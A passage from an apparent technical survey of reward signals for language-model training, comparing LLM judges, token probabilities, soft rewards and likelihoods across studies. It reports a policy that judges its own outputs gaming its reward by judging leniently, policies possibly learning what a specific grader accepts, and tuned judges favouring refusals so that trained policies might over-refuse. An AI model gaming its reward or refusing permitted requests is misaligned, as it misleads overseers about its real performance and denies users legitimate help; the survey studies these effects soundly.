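If the judge always writes its most probable score, both responses get a 7 and the policy learns nothing from the pair. With mean scores, A is ahead by 1.4 points. A developer who can see only the judge's text can approximate the mean by sampling the rating several times and averaging. For A, the average of eight samples would typically be within about 0.3 points of the mean, 7.7.

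The second and third methods also compute likelihoods, since both use the probability of a continuation of a prompt. A judge reward differs from a likelihood reward in the question being asked and usually in how the model was trained. Scoring a single token also removes the penalty on long responses that comes from summing log-probabilities, although the judge may still be biased toward longer or shorter responses.

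### When token probabilities mislead

Reading a judge's verdict from the first generated token assumes that the judge would have started with its verdict. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested five small open-weight judges on pairs of responses and told them to answer in one character. On technical questions, three Qwen3 judges would have started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs.

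The code can still compare the two verdict tokens in such cases, but the result mostly reflects position. The probabilities favoured the same position in both orders for 90% of these pairs, almost always the first position. When the judge wrote out its answer, it did so for 47.5% of them. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions, because the judges were near chance on these pairs with either method. A developer should count how often the judge's most probable first token is actually a verdict before relying on first-token probabilities.

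Token probabilities can also be overconfident. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared them, on 490 pairs, with probabilities that the judge wrote out when asked. Where the token probabilities gave response A an average chance of 3%, it won 31% of the time. The average calibration error was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for written ones, but where the written probabilities averaged 69%, A won only 46% of the time. Such errors matter most in training, which depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order.

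### The judgment-distribution study

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) has the most systematic comparison of these methods. It tested GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Prometheus-2-7B, an open model trained for judging, on 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which all human raters agreed. The judges rated each response on its own from 1 to 9, rated two together, or picked the better of two, with and without writing a brief explanation first.

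Wang and colleagues compared the most probable verdict with the mean for each combination, and the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. These cases reuse the same models and data, so they are not independent tests, but the gains were often large. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for separate ratings.

| Accuracy (%) | Most likely score, reasoning first | Mean, reasoning first | Most likely score, no reasoning | Mean, no reasoning |
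|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Nearly all the gain from using the mean comes from breaking ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean was right on 72% of those. The study counts a tie as half a correct answer, so breaking them adds about 3.7 points, close to the observed gain of 4.0. Llama's scores tied on 35% of pairs, and by the same calculation, breaking those ties accounts for 6.7 points of its 7.1-point gain.

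On a finer scale, from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores still tied on 20% of pairs and Llama's on 24%, and accuracy fell slightly for both. A small penalty for uncertainty, which lowered a response's mean score when the judge assigned some probability to low scores, raised accuracy by a further 0.4 to 0.6 points.

Probabilities also help when the order of two responses affects the verdict. Suppose the judge gives response A a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The two written verdicts contradict each other, but the average probability of 0.6 still favours A. In one test on RewardBench with Llama, which could choose either response or a tie, combining the written verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy, while averaging the probabilities before choosing gave 73.1%.

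Wang and colleagues measured only accuracy on fixed pairs and did not train a policy on any of these scores.

### What reasoning does to the spread of scores

In the table, having the judge reason before scoring lowered the accuracy of the mean for every model, by 6.5 points on average. It also narrowed the distribution of scores. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's average standard deviation fell from about 0.8 points on the 1-to-9 scale to 0.3, and Llama's fell from about 0.8 to 0.5. Once a judge has written that a response is thorough but slightly wrong, its rating is nearly settled, so the mean adds little information beyond the most likely score.

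Bai and colleagues found the same problem in 2022. When their judge reasoned before answering, its probabilities were nearly 0 or 1, and training worked best when they limited every label to between 0.40 and 0.60. A label of 0.98 became 0.60, which still marked the same response as better, but with much less confidence.

Wang and colleagues measured the spread after a single explanation, so their measurement misses cases where the judge might have argued for a 5 in one explanation and an 8 in another. Sampling several explanations can capture some of this disagreement, but the results vary. Lee and colleagues found that averaging over sampled explanations lowered agreement with people. Liu and colleagues found that summing ratings from eight samples raised an ordinary judge's average on four benchmarks from 67.0 to 67.6, or to 68.1 with token probabilities as weights. Their own judge, trained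 to write varied principles and critiques, gained more, from 67.9 to 70.6.

Reasoning still helps in some formats. When Llama-3.1-8B picked the better of two responses, Wang and colleagues measured 74.2% accuracy with reasoning and 68.6% without it. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger difference for the same model and benchmark, 75.2% against 60.6%, using a majority vote over 32 samples. The two studies agree when only this format is compared. GPT-4o, however, picked the better response more accurately without reasoning on RewardBench (90.5% against 88.6%).

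The kind of reasoning probably matters too. Wang and colleagues asked for a brief explanation and tried one prompt for each format. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) used Qwen3 models with a built-in thinking mode, which raised the average score on a multilingual version of RewardBench from 75.6 to 84.5. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured whether a judge's ratings and comparisons agreed. On hard questions, weaker judges often became less consistent without reasoning, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved. A developer should therefore test the chosen judge with and without reasoning, and should use the mean in the test, because comparing only written verdicts hides much of the harm reasoning does.

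### Soft rewards when a reference answer is available

Judging is easier with a reference answer, because the judge only has to decide whether two answers match. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) show the judge the question, the reference answer and the last step of the policy's solution, and ask for "YES" or "NO". Their soft reward is the probability of "YES" if the judge answers "YES", and 1 minus the probability of "NO" if it answers "NO". A "NO" with probability 0.7 therefore gives a reward of 0.3, whereas a binary reward would be 0.

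Unlike the likelihood of the reference answer, this reward can give credit for an equivalent answer in another form, as long as the judge recognizes the match.

Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 30,000 school mathematics problems and, separately, on 30,000 college exam questions from many subjects. The judge was either Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct or a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on 160,000 of the larger model's verdicts. On mathematics, soft and binary rewards led to scores within a point of each other in every comparison. On the college questions, the results were mixed and depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm.

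| Accuracy on college questions (%) | Binary reward | Soft reward |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, 72B judge | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| REINFORCE, 7B judge | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| REINFORCE++, 72B judge | 30.3 | 28.8 |
| REINFORCE++, 7B judge | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| RLOO, 72B judge | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| RLOO, 7B judge | 28.1 | 30.0 |

Su and colleagues highlight the gain from 27.3% to 31.2%. But the best binary result is 30.3%, so the gap is only 0.9 points when each reward is used with an algorithm that suits it. They also write that soft rewards scale better with more data, although their scaling experiment used binary rewards.

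The same Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct model graded the trained policies. Its verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's, but it had also supplied the training reward or been used to train the judge that did. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from the policies learning what this judge accepts.

### Soft rewards and self-verification

Many requests have several requirements and no reference answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) turns each request into a checklist and asks a judge about every item. The judge writes yes or no for each item, and the reward is the share of items that pass. "Soft" has a different meaning here and refers to this fractional reward. If a request asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", a response that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3.

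Asking about each requirement separately can reduce the noise in the reward. A single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of up to 1/4, while the average of $K$ verdicts has a variance of at most $1/(4K)$ if their errors are independent, which Dash and colleagues acknowledge is an idealization. Their measurements also suggest that these narrower questions are easier. GPT-OSS-20B recognized 47.7% of fully correct responses when judging them as a whole, but 87.3% of satisfied requirements when judging them one at a time. A drawback is that incomplete responses earn some reward.

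IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, using a program to check the responses. Training Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, raised its IFEval score from 73.9% to 84.2% with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and to 85.0% with GPT-OSS-120B. Training on the program's verdicts instead raised the score to 88.9%.

In the self-verifying version, the policy judges its own responses, so training needs no separate judge. The policy can then increase its reward by judging more leniently, and without safeguards the score fell to 55.1%. To prevent this, Dash and colleagues also trained the policy as a judge, on labelled examples and on its own recent verdicts, had it judge every item several times, and penalized it for saying yes to items in responses that failed overall. With eight verdicts per item, the score reached 77.0% after 100 training steps.

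This gain is much smaller than the one from an outside judge, though the runs with an outside judge lasted 500 steps. The labelled examples may also account for a good part of this gain. When Dash and colleagues separately tested the initial policy as the judge, without training it to judge, the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, no better than at the start.

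## Checking accuracy against known preferences

Accuracy figures for likelihoods and judges rarely come from the same experiment. The models, test pairs and effort put into the prompts all differ, so comparing published figures is a poor guide to which reward is better. A fair test would use the base and tuned versions of one model to score the same pairs, each once by likelihood and once by verdict. The four accuracies would then separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the scoring method. None of the studies below includes all four for human preferences, but several compare two of them.

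### How to run a fair test

The base and instruction-tuned models need to share the same pretraining. If a base Llama model is less accurate than a tuned Qwen model, the cause may be the pretraining data or the model's size rather than the tuning.

Every scorer should also be tested on the same pairs, which makes small gaps easier to detect. Suppose two scorers get 70% and 67% right. If each is tested on a separate set of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the 3-point gap is about 2.1 points, so chance could easily produce it. On a shared set, only the pairs where the scorers disagree affect the gap. If the better scorer alone is right on 65 pairs and the other alone is right on 35, the standard error falls to about 1 point, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

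A judge that compares two responses must be tested with each pair in both orders. Suppose it picks the preferred response 85% of the time when that response comes first and 55% when it comes second. A test that always lists the preferred response first will give an accuracy of 85%, although the judge's accuracy over both orders is 70%. A likelihood is computed for each response separately, so testing only one order distorts the judge's measured accuracy but not the base model's.

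Response length can skew measured accuracy in either direction. If people preferred the longer response in 65% of pairs, a scorer that only counts words gets 65%, and one that always picks the shorter response gets 35%. Summed log-probabilities lean towards short responses, and many judges lean towards long ones. To control for this, the tester can use pairs of similar length or include length in the statistical analysis. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) took the second approach. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models from pretraining through fine-tuning and DPO, and found that training made the judges more sensitive to length and order. Skipping these controls therefore affects tuned judges more than base ones.

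Each scorer also needs a prompt that suits it. The tester should try the same number of prompts for each scorer on separate development pairs, then run the final test once. Otherwise the result partly reflects which scorer had more prompt tuning. Small development sets also make the chosen prompt look more accurate than it is. With 50 pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 7 points, so the best of 20 equally good prompts will look about 13 points too accurate.

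Finally, it is worth checking that each scorer can do the task at all, for instance by having it compare real responses with copies whose words are in random order. A scorer that fails this check may get 50% on the real pairs because it can't handle the format, regardless of how well it can judge quality.

### The same yes-or-no question for base and tuned models

In *IPO* (implicit preference optimization), Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) showed models one response at a time, asked whether each was good and compared the probabilities of "Yes". They tested base and tuned versions of six models on RewardBench with the same prompts. The table averages the appendix's 23 subsets by category, using the paper's method for tuned models. Each cell gives the base model's accuracy, then the tuned model's.

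| Accuracy (%), base / tuned | Chat | Code | Math | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54.7 / 64.4 | 50.5 / 52.8 | 23.5 / 88.1 | 59.5 / 80.5 | 47.0 / 71.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.3 / 62.1 | 61.6 / 67.2 | 98.2 / 98.2 | 52.2 / 80.2 | 66.3 / 76.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.5 / 59.6 | 54.4 / 73.9 | 77.2 / 55.0 | 62.5 / 87.9 | 61.9 / 69.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.0 / 61.3 | 68.7 / 70.9 | 98.0 / 96.2 | 54.6 / 83.9 | 67.6 / 78.1 |
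| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.2 / 60.9 | 81.3 / 80.6 | 24.6 / 46.3 | 59.3 / 86.1 | 53.8 / 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8 / 78.3 | 85.8 / 83.1 | 68.5 / 56.2 | 85.1 / 93.2 | 75.0 / 77.7 |

The tuned version had the higher average in all six families. On individual subsets, it scored higher in 104 of 138 comparisons, lower in 27 and the same in 7. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model trained on preferences, averaged 88.2% on the same measure, higher than every model in the table.

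The largest gap is on safety, and it comes from refusals. On the four subsets where refusing is the right response, the tuned version of every model was more accurate. On the fifth, where the right response is to help with a harmless request that sounds dangerous, the base version was more accurate for three models and the tuned version for two, with one tie. Tuning seems to have made these judges favor refusals more than it improved their ability to tell when one is needed, so a policy trained on their judgments might learn to refuse too often.

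The scores in the mathematics column are hard to trust, because the two 3-billion-parameter Llama models score 98.2% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs but only 46.4% and 48.5% on RM-Bench's. They are probably responding to some feature that separates the preferred and rejected answers in RewardBench, such as formatting, rather than checking the solutions. The same feature could explain why the smallest base model scores 23.5%, far below chance. On RM-Bench's code and mathematics pairs, every base and tuned model in the study scores between 45% and 59%, so tuning makes little difference on these harder pairs.

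The comparison also favoured the tuned models because the prompts were chosen to suit one. Garg and colleagues selected them by testing candidates on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using 50 items from each category of RewardBench, the same benchmark used in the comparison. When they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts written for randomly chosen categories, its average fell from 77.7% to 58.4%. That 19-point drop is larger than the gap between base and tuned versions in five of the six families. A base model with prompts chosen for it could do better than the table suggests, though it is hard to say by how much.

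### "Yes" probabilities against ratings

Garg and colleagues also had eight tuned models rate each response on a scale of up to 5. The probability of "Yes" was far more accurate than these ratings, at 77.7% against 49.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 78.1% against 17.4% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. They attribute the gap to frequent ties, in which a model gave both responses the same rating.

The probability of "Yes" is more accurate than the ratings, but the size of its advantage is uncertain, partly because of how the study counts ties. The preferred response must score strictly higher, so a tie counts as an error. Mistral's ratings got only 1.6% of code pairs right, so nearly all of the pairs must have tied. If all the remaining pairs tied, giving half credit for ties would raise that figure to 50.8%. Under the same assumption, which favors the ratings, the probability of "Yes" still has the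 higher average accuracy for all eight models, but its lead is 1 to 19 points instead of the published 28 to 61. The size of the advantage is also uncertain because the ratings used a different prompt, which did not vary by category.

Comparing two responses directly came closer to matching the accuracy of using the probability of "Yes". GPT-4o-mini averaged 82.6% with the probability of "Yes" and 80.9% when it picked the better of two responses. On mathematics, direct comparison was more accurate, at 73.4% against 59.5%, perhaps because a model can find an error more easily with another solution beside it.

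In a training test of the score, Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote four responses to each of 4,000 prompts. DPO then trained the model to favour the response with the highest probability of "Yes" over the one with the lowest. Its average on five benchmarks rose from 53.5 to 54.4. Training on Skywork's choices gave 53.1, and training on the model's own ratings gave 48.0. Each figure comes from a single run, so 53.5, 54.4 and 53.1 are too close to rank.

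### Rubrics for base and tuned judges

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) had judges score texts on 24 separate criteria, rather than give one overall yes-or-no verdict, and fitted a model to predict human decisions from the scores. The decisions were whether a conference accepted a paper, whether a US agency responded to a public comment on a proposed rule, and whether readers upvoted a story. The judges were base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

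Each judge first had to score real texts above scrambled ones with an AUC of at least 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. Spangher and colleagues read Gemma's scores from its token probabilities. The base version failed on all three tasks, with AUCs of 0.75, 0.47 and 0.63, while the tuned version passed on all three. The Llama judges wrote out their scores, and both used the scale poorly. The base version gave only 0 or 10, and the tuned version gave the same score in 95% of its answers about stories. Spangher and colleagues conclude that base models of this size cannot judge texts against a rubric.

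They then optimized the prompts separately for each judge. An outside model rewrote each criterion's instructions, and a rewrite counted as better if a reader who saw only the highest- and lowest-scoring texts could work out the criterion. This process used no human decisions, so the prompts could not be fitted to them. The table gives the AUC for predicting those decisions with the optimized prompts. Every judge's scores were read from token probabilities.

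| AUC, optimized prompts | Gemma base | Gemma tuned | Llama base | Llama tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper accepted | 0.568 | 0.668 | 0.570 | 0.632 |
| Public comment answered | 0.596 | 0.653 | 0.638 | 0.691 |
| Story upvoted | 0.573 | 0.646 | 0.601 | 0.592 |

Tuning helped in five of the six comparisons. It may have taught the model how to apply a rubric or what reviewers and readers value. According to the paper, the design cannot separate these two explanations, because if a base model can't use the rubric, its scores don't reveal what it has learned about the field.

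Base models can do better with a different format. Nik Khah and Bahreini showed their judges two stories followed by "The more creative response is Response" and compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. Both 7-billion-parameter base models passed the scrambled-text check, which required picking the real story at least 80% of the time. Every trained version failed it, and one preferred the scrambled story in 87% of cases. When "better" replaced "creative" in the prompt, all the judges passed. The base models' failures on the rubric therefore show only that they couldn't judge in that format.

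This study also measured how much verdicts depend on likelihood. The average pair of stories differed by 0.45 in log-probability per token under the OLMo-2 base model. A difference of that size shifted the same model's verdict on which story was better only about 2.6 percentage points towards the more predictable story. Likelihoods and verdicts can therefore be nearly unrelated even when both come from one base model. The study had no human preferences for these stories, so we can't tell which signal was more accurate.

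### Working code and slightly broken code

Code makes it easier to see how the errors of judges and log-probability differ. *Semantic vs. Structural Signals* (Fedrushkov, He and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with the log-probability of a program given its task on HumanEval-X, a set of programming problems in several languages. The judges, especially the larger ones, did better than log-probability on code written by models. But they failed to tell correct solutions from copies with one small change, while log-probability separated the two consistently.

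Suppose two models independently write programs for the same task, one 60 tokens long and the other 120, and both programs average a log-probability of −0.4 per token. Their summed log-probabilities are −24 and −48. If a bug in the shorter program lowers its sum by 4, to −28, that sum is still far higher than the longer program's. Differences in length, variable names and approach outweigh the bug's effect on the sums. A judge can ignore most of these differences and assess whether the approach fits the task.

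Changing `range(n)` to `range(n+1)` in a correct program leaves nearly every token the same, so most of the log-probability cancels in a comparison of the two versions. The remaining difference comes mainly from the unexpected `+1`. A judge that evaluates each version's general approach easily misses the change, because both versions follow the same sensible plan.

Log-probability may fall because the change is unusual rather than wrong. A harmless but odd edit would lower it too, and a model that saw the standard solution in pretraining would give almost any altered version a lower probability. A proper test therefore needs harmless edits as a control. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) uses this control for judges. In its main comparison, edits that broke a program lowered the probability the judges gave it by 0.49 to 0.69 on average, while harmless edits lowered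 it by less than 0.1. All four judges could separate the two kinds of edit, so judges do not inevitably miss small bugs. The study also agrees with Fedrushkov and colleagues that ranking real submissions and noticing broken code are separate abilities, so a developer should test both.

### Subjective writing

Judges have more trouble when neither response contains an obvious error. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, with 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of creative and practical writing. The benchmark excludes responses with factual or serious grammatical errors, and includes a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better response. Fourteen language-model judges averaged 53.9% accuracy, compared with 58.2% for seven reward models trained on preferences.

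Both averages cover a wide range. In English, the judges scored from 46.4% to 68.7%, and those with extra reasoning did no better as a group. Four reward models that output only a number averaged 52.7%. The often-quoted figure of 81.8% is the English result of a single reward model that reasons before it scores. That model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two of its kind scored between 50% and 63%.

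The 4.3-point gap between judges and reward models is less certain than it looks. Two reward models have identical published English results in every genre, which suggests a copying error. The protocol does not mention reversing the order of the responses, so position bias may have moved the judges' accuracy towards 50%. The length matching is also loose, since the preferred English responses vary in length about three times as much as the rejected ones.

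Spangher and colleagues provide newer figures for stories from a Reddit writing forum. A 31-billion-parameter tuned judge asked directly to predict upvotes had an AUC of 0.607. When the judge scored stories on a large set of written criteria, the AUC rose to about 0.67, while an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the votes reached 0.792. More criteria and better prompts did not close the gap. Spangher and colleagues argue that part of what readers like is hard to put into words, which would limit any reward based on a written rubric.

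Upvotes are an imperfect measure of quality, though. Posting time and order alone predicted them with an AUC of 0.829, better than the trained model did. Among stories with a similar place in the posting order, the trained model's lead over the criteria shrank by about 30% but remained. The evidence still favours training on readers' choices for this kind of task, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

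### Preference for a judge's own outputs

Judges can also favour text they wrote themselves, which matters when the policy and the judge are the same model. A high win rate for a judge's own responses doesn't prove this, because the responses may be better. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the win rate that a panel of three other models gives the same responses from the judge's. If the judge prefers its own responses 60% of the time and the panel prefers them 50% of the time, the judge's self-preference is 10 points. The panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test pairs.

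The judges evaluated each pair of responses in both orders, and the base models received two worked examples. In one comparison, Llama-3.1-8B had a self-preference of 25.6 points as a base model and 0.2 points after instruction tuning. Larger models generally showed less self-preference. Among tuned Qwen2.5 models paired with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it fell from 41.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 points at 14 billion.

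Some apparent self-preference may be poor judging rather than favouritism. If a small model's responses are better only 10% of the time but it judges at random, it will choose them 50% of the time and appear to favour itself by 40 percentage points. Comparing error rates in each direction can separate the two. A random judge rejects its own better responses as often as it accepts its own worse ones, whereas a biased judge mostly makes the second error.

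Style seems to contribute to self-preference. When another model rewrote all the responses in the same lively style, the Llama-3.1-8B base model's self-preference against its 70-billion-parameter counterpart fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. A simpler precaution is to use a judge from another model family. *DevBench* (2026), a code-completion benchmark, uses a judge from a different provider than any model it tests. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with human scores, although the two differed widely on 11% of completions.

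Likelihood rewards have a related built-in bias because a policy that starts as a copy of the scorer initially writes text to which the scorer assigns high probability.

### Which signal suits which task

An instruction-tuned judge is the better first choice when a request has stated requirements or the responses take different approaches, because it can ignore differences in wording that would change a likelihood. The same applies to whole programs when no tests are available. To check accuracy on safety, the developer should include harmless requests that sound dangerous and confirm that the judge doesn't simply approve of refusals.

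Likelihoods are most useful when the candidates share nearly all their text, as with small edits to a program. They are a poor choice when a wrong answer is more polished than the right one, as in RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the endogenous reward did no better than chance. Judges and likelihoods make different errors on code, so using a likelihood to flag suspicious edits for a judge to examine may work better than either alone, but this still needs testing.

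It is reasonable to use a base model's verdicts for judgements that most people share, as long as the prompt includes examples. Internal Coherence Maximization can supply those examples without human labels. For creative writing, a developer who has data on readers' choices should train a reward model on it. Without that data, an untrained judge's score is weak evidence of quality, and nobody has yet shown that a base model's likelihood does better on length-matched pairs.

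## Checking sensitivity to wording, surface form and choice of model

An accuracy figure applies to one scoring model, one prompt and one style of response. Changing any of these can change the figure, even if the quality of the responses stays the same. To measure each effect, a developer can reword the judging prompt, paraphrase the responses or swap the scoring model, changing one thing at a time.

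### Rewording the judging prompt

The basic test gives a judge the same items under two equivalent prompts and counts how often the verdicts match. A judge's verdict can also change when the same prompt is repeated, so the test needs a baseline. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) takes a judge's agreement across two wordings and subtracts its agreement across repeats of the same prompt. One of its prompt pairs is "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

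Suppose a judge answers "Yes" with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.7 under the other. Its answers agree across wordings 66% of the time. It agrees with itself 82% of the time under the first wording and 58% under the second, or 70% on average, so rewording costs 4 points. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the probabilities of answer $k$ under the two wordings, the expected difference is

$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_k(p_k-q_k)^2.$$

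This is never positive, so only its size is informative. A judge that always output its most probable answer would output "Yes" both times and show no loss. A test on written verdicts can therefore miss a shift in the probability of "Yes", which matters when that probability is the reward.

The study covered 25 judges and 880 items.

| Task | Possible answers | Change in agreement from rewording (points) |
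|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | −18.1 |
| Say whether a statement is accurate | Yes or no | −5.7 |
| Pick the response people preferred | A or B | −4.5 |
| Pick the more relevant passage | A or B | −3.4 |

Judges from the same company tend to behave alike. After allowing for this, only the losses on coherence and accuracy clearly exceeded 2 points, the threshold for a meaningful loss. Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives judges more neighbouring ratings to switch between. When the ratings were reduced to "high" and "low", the loss shrank to 7.4 points. Nobody independently confirmed that the paired prompts call for the same judgement, so some of the loss may reflect real differences in meaning.

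Comparing judges requires knowing both how often each judge agrees with itself on repeated prompts and how much of that agreement it loses when the wording changes. On coherence, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost only 2 points, from 74% to 72%, while Claude Haiku lost 21, from nearly 100% to 79%. Haiku was still more consistent than DeepSeek both on repeated prompts and across wordings.

Agreement on each item can also be too strict a test for a reward. If a new wording turns ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 2 into 4, 3, 3 and 1, every rating changes, but GRPO computes the same advantages. A developer should therefore also compare the advantages within each group under both prompts.

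The prompt can also affect which judge looks best. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges with three prompts on 2,205 response pairs in seven languages. People had compared the pairs on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The same judge ranked first under all three prompts in only 4 of the 35 combinations of language and criterion.

The full rankings were more stable. Their average rank correlation between prompts was 0.59, which means about 80% of judge pairs kept their order. Without three weak judges that often gave no usable verdict, the correlation fell to 0.47.

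Chance probably explains some of the changes in the top ranks. Each judge answered only once, and the languages other than English had 86 to 200 pairs each, so judges of similar accuracy could easily swap places. The prompts also differed in output format as well as wording, and one explicitly allowed a tie when both responses were equally bad, while the other two mentioned only equally good ones. The result is a good reason not to choose a judge based on one prompt, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rewording.

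Taking the majority of repeated verdicts removes much of the random variation. In a small test with two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), switching to an equivalent prompt still changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

### Swapping the order of the responses

When Mikhailov and colleagues reversed the order of the two responses, the judges kept their verdict 64.8% of the time on average. They chose the response shown first in both orders in 15.0% of cases and the response shown second in both orders in 4.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 kept 87.4% of its verdicts, while Qwen2.5-7B kept 31.1%.

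A judge can be unstable without favouring either position overall. Qwen3-32B chose the two positions almost equally often but kept only 68.1% of its verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first position's win rate is from 50%, and reports gaps from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen3-8B. A judge that picked at random would score close to zero on this measure, so it should not be the only check.

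The direction of position bias depends on the judge. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries when their order was swapped, and in 794 of them it chose the summary in second position both times. A correction that assumes a preference for the first response would make this judge worse. Averaging over both orders works whichever position the judge prefers.

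Newer judges are not clearly better. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests, including one for position. Five judges from 2026 changed a median of 9.7 verdicts per 100 beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. Long responses can be especially difficult to judge. In one dataset from *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 78.7% of pairs when the order of the responses was swapped.

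Most order effects occur on pairs of responses that are similar in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that these pairs matter least when the aim is to rank models. They matter more in reinforcement learning, because a policy's responses to the same prompt are often close in quality and the update depends on the differences between them.

Rating one response at a time avoids this problem, but the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores can affect the rating. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this by rotating the list so that every score appears equally often in each position.

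### Asking which response is worse

Asking a judge which of two responses is better should produce the same ranking as asking which is worse. In *GRP*, Song, Zheng and Luo (2025) replaced "better" with "worse" in a judging prompt and reversed the meaning of the verdicts. A judgment counted as correct only if the judge was right with the responses in both orders. On 350 pairs from JudgeBench, the change raised accuracy from 61.7% to 66.2% for GPT-4o, from 60.0% to 66.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 57.1% to 59.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On another 270 pairs, the gains were 0.7, 1.9 and 6.0 points respectively.

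Song and colleagues suggest that spotting one flaw is easier than showing that a response is better, especially in mathematics. The results for the other two judges fit this explanation, but GPT-4o got one fewer mathematics pair right and made its largest gain on knowledge questions. The gains may also come partly from fewer contradictions between the two orders, which the scoring counts as errors. These judges are old, so a developer should test both questions on the current judge before adopting either.

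Wording also affects comparisons that have an objective answer. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) tested models on simple numerical comparisons and found that words such as "more" and "less" in the question caused errors in a consistent direction. Pan and colleagues describe the answers as moving towards the word in the question.

*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) uses a good test to separate the effect of reversing a question from that of rewording it. It asks "Which city is larger?" in several ways and then asks which is smaller. Disagreement among the first set of answers shows sensitivity to phrasing, and any further disagreement between the two sets comes from reversing the question.

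### Paraphrasing the responses

A reward can also depend on how a response expresses its content. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds of reward model trained on human or AI preferences. One kind uses the log-ratio between the trained model and a reference model, usually the model it started from. The other uses a linear head, a learned vector $u$ that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response, $h_{x,y}$, into a single number:

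$$r_{\text{head}}(x,y)=\langle u,h_{x,y}\rangle.$$

Both can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry objective. To see why they generalize differently, Razin and colleagues hold the internal representations fixed and take one training step on a pair in which people preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$. For some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$, the linear head's reward changes by

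$$\Delta r_{\text{head}}=\eta g\,\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\,h_{x,y^+}-h_{x,y^-}\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The reward rises if the representation of $\bar y$ is closer in direction to that of the preferred response, even if the two share no words.

With a log-ratio, the change depends on a comparison of every token in $\bar y$ with every token in the training responses. For a token $a$ in $\bar y$ and a token $b$ in a training response, the coefficient is

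$$\rho(a,b)=\mathbb{1}[a=b]-p_b(a)-p_a(b)+\sum_w p_a(w)\,p_b(w),$$

where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the model's next-token probabilities just before $a$ and $b$. The coefficient is positive if the tokens match. It can be negative if they differ, particularly when each would have been a likely choice in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

In this example, a prompt has four possible one-word replies. Training teaches the model to prefer "Yes" to "No", and "Sure" and "Nope" never appear in the training data. Each reply's reward changes in proportion to its value in the last column.

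| Reply | Probability before | Coefficient with "Yes" | Coefficient with "No" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.36 | −0.24 | 0.60 |
| No | 0.1 | −0.24 | 1.16 | −1.40 |
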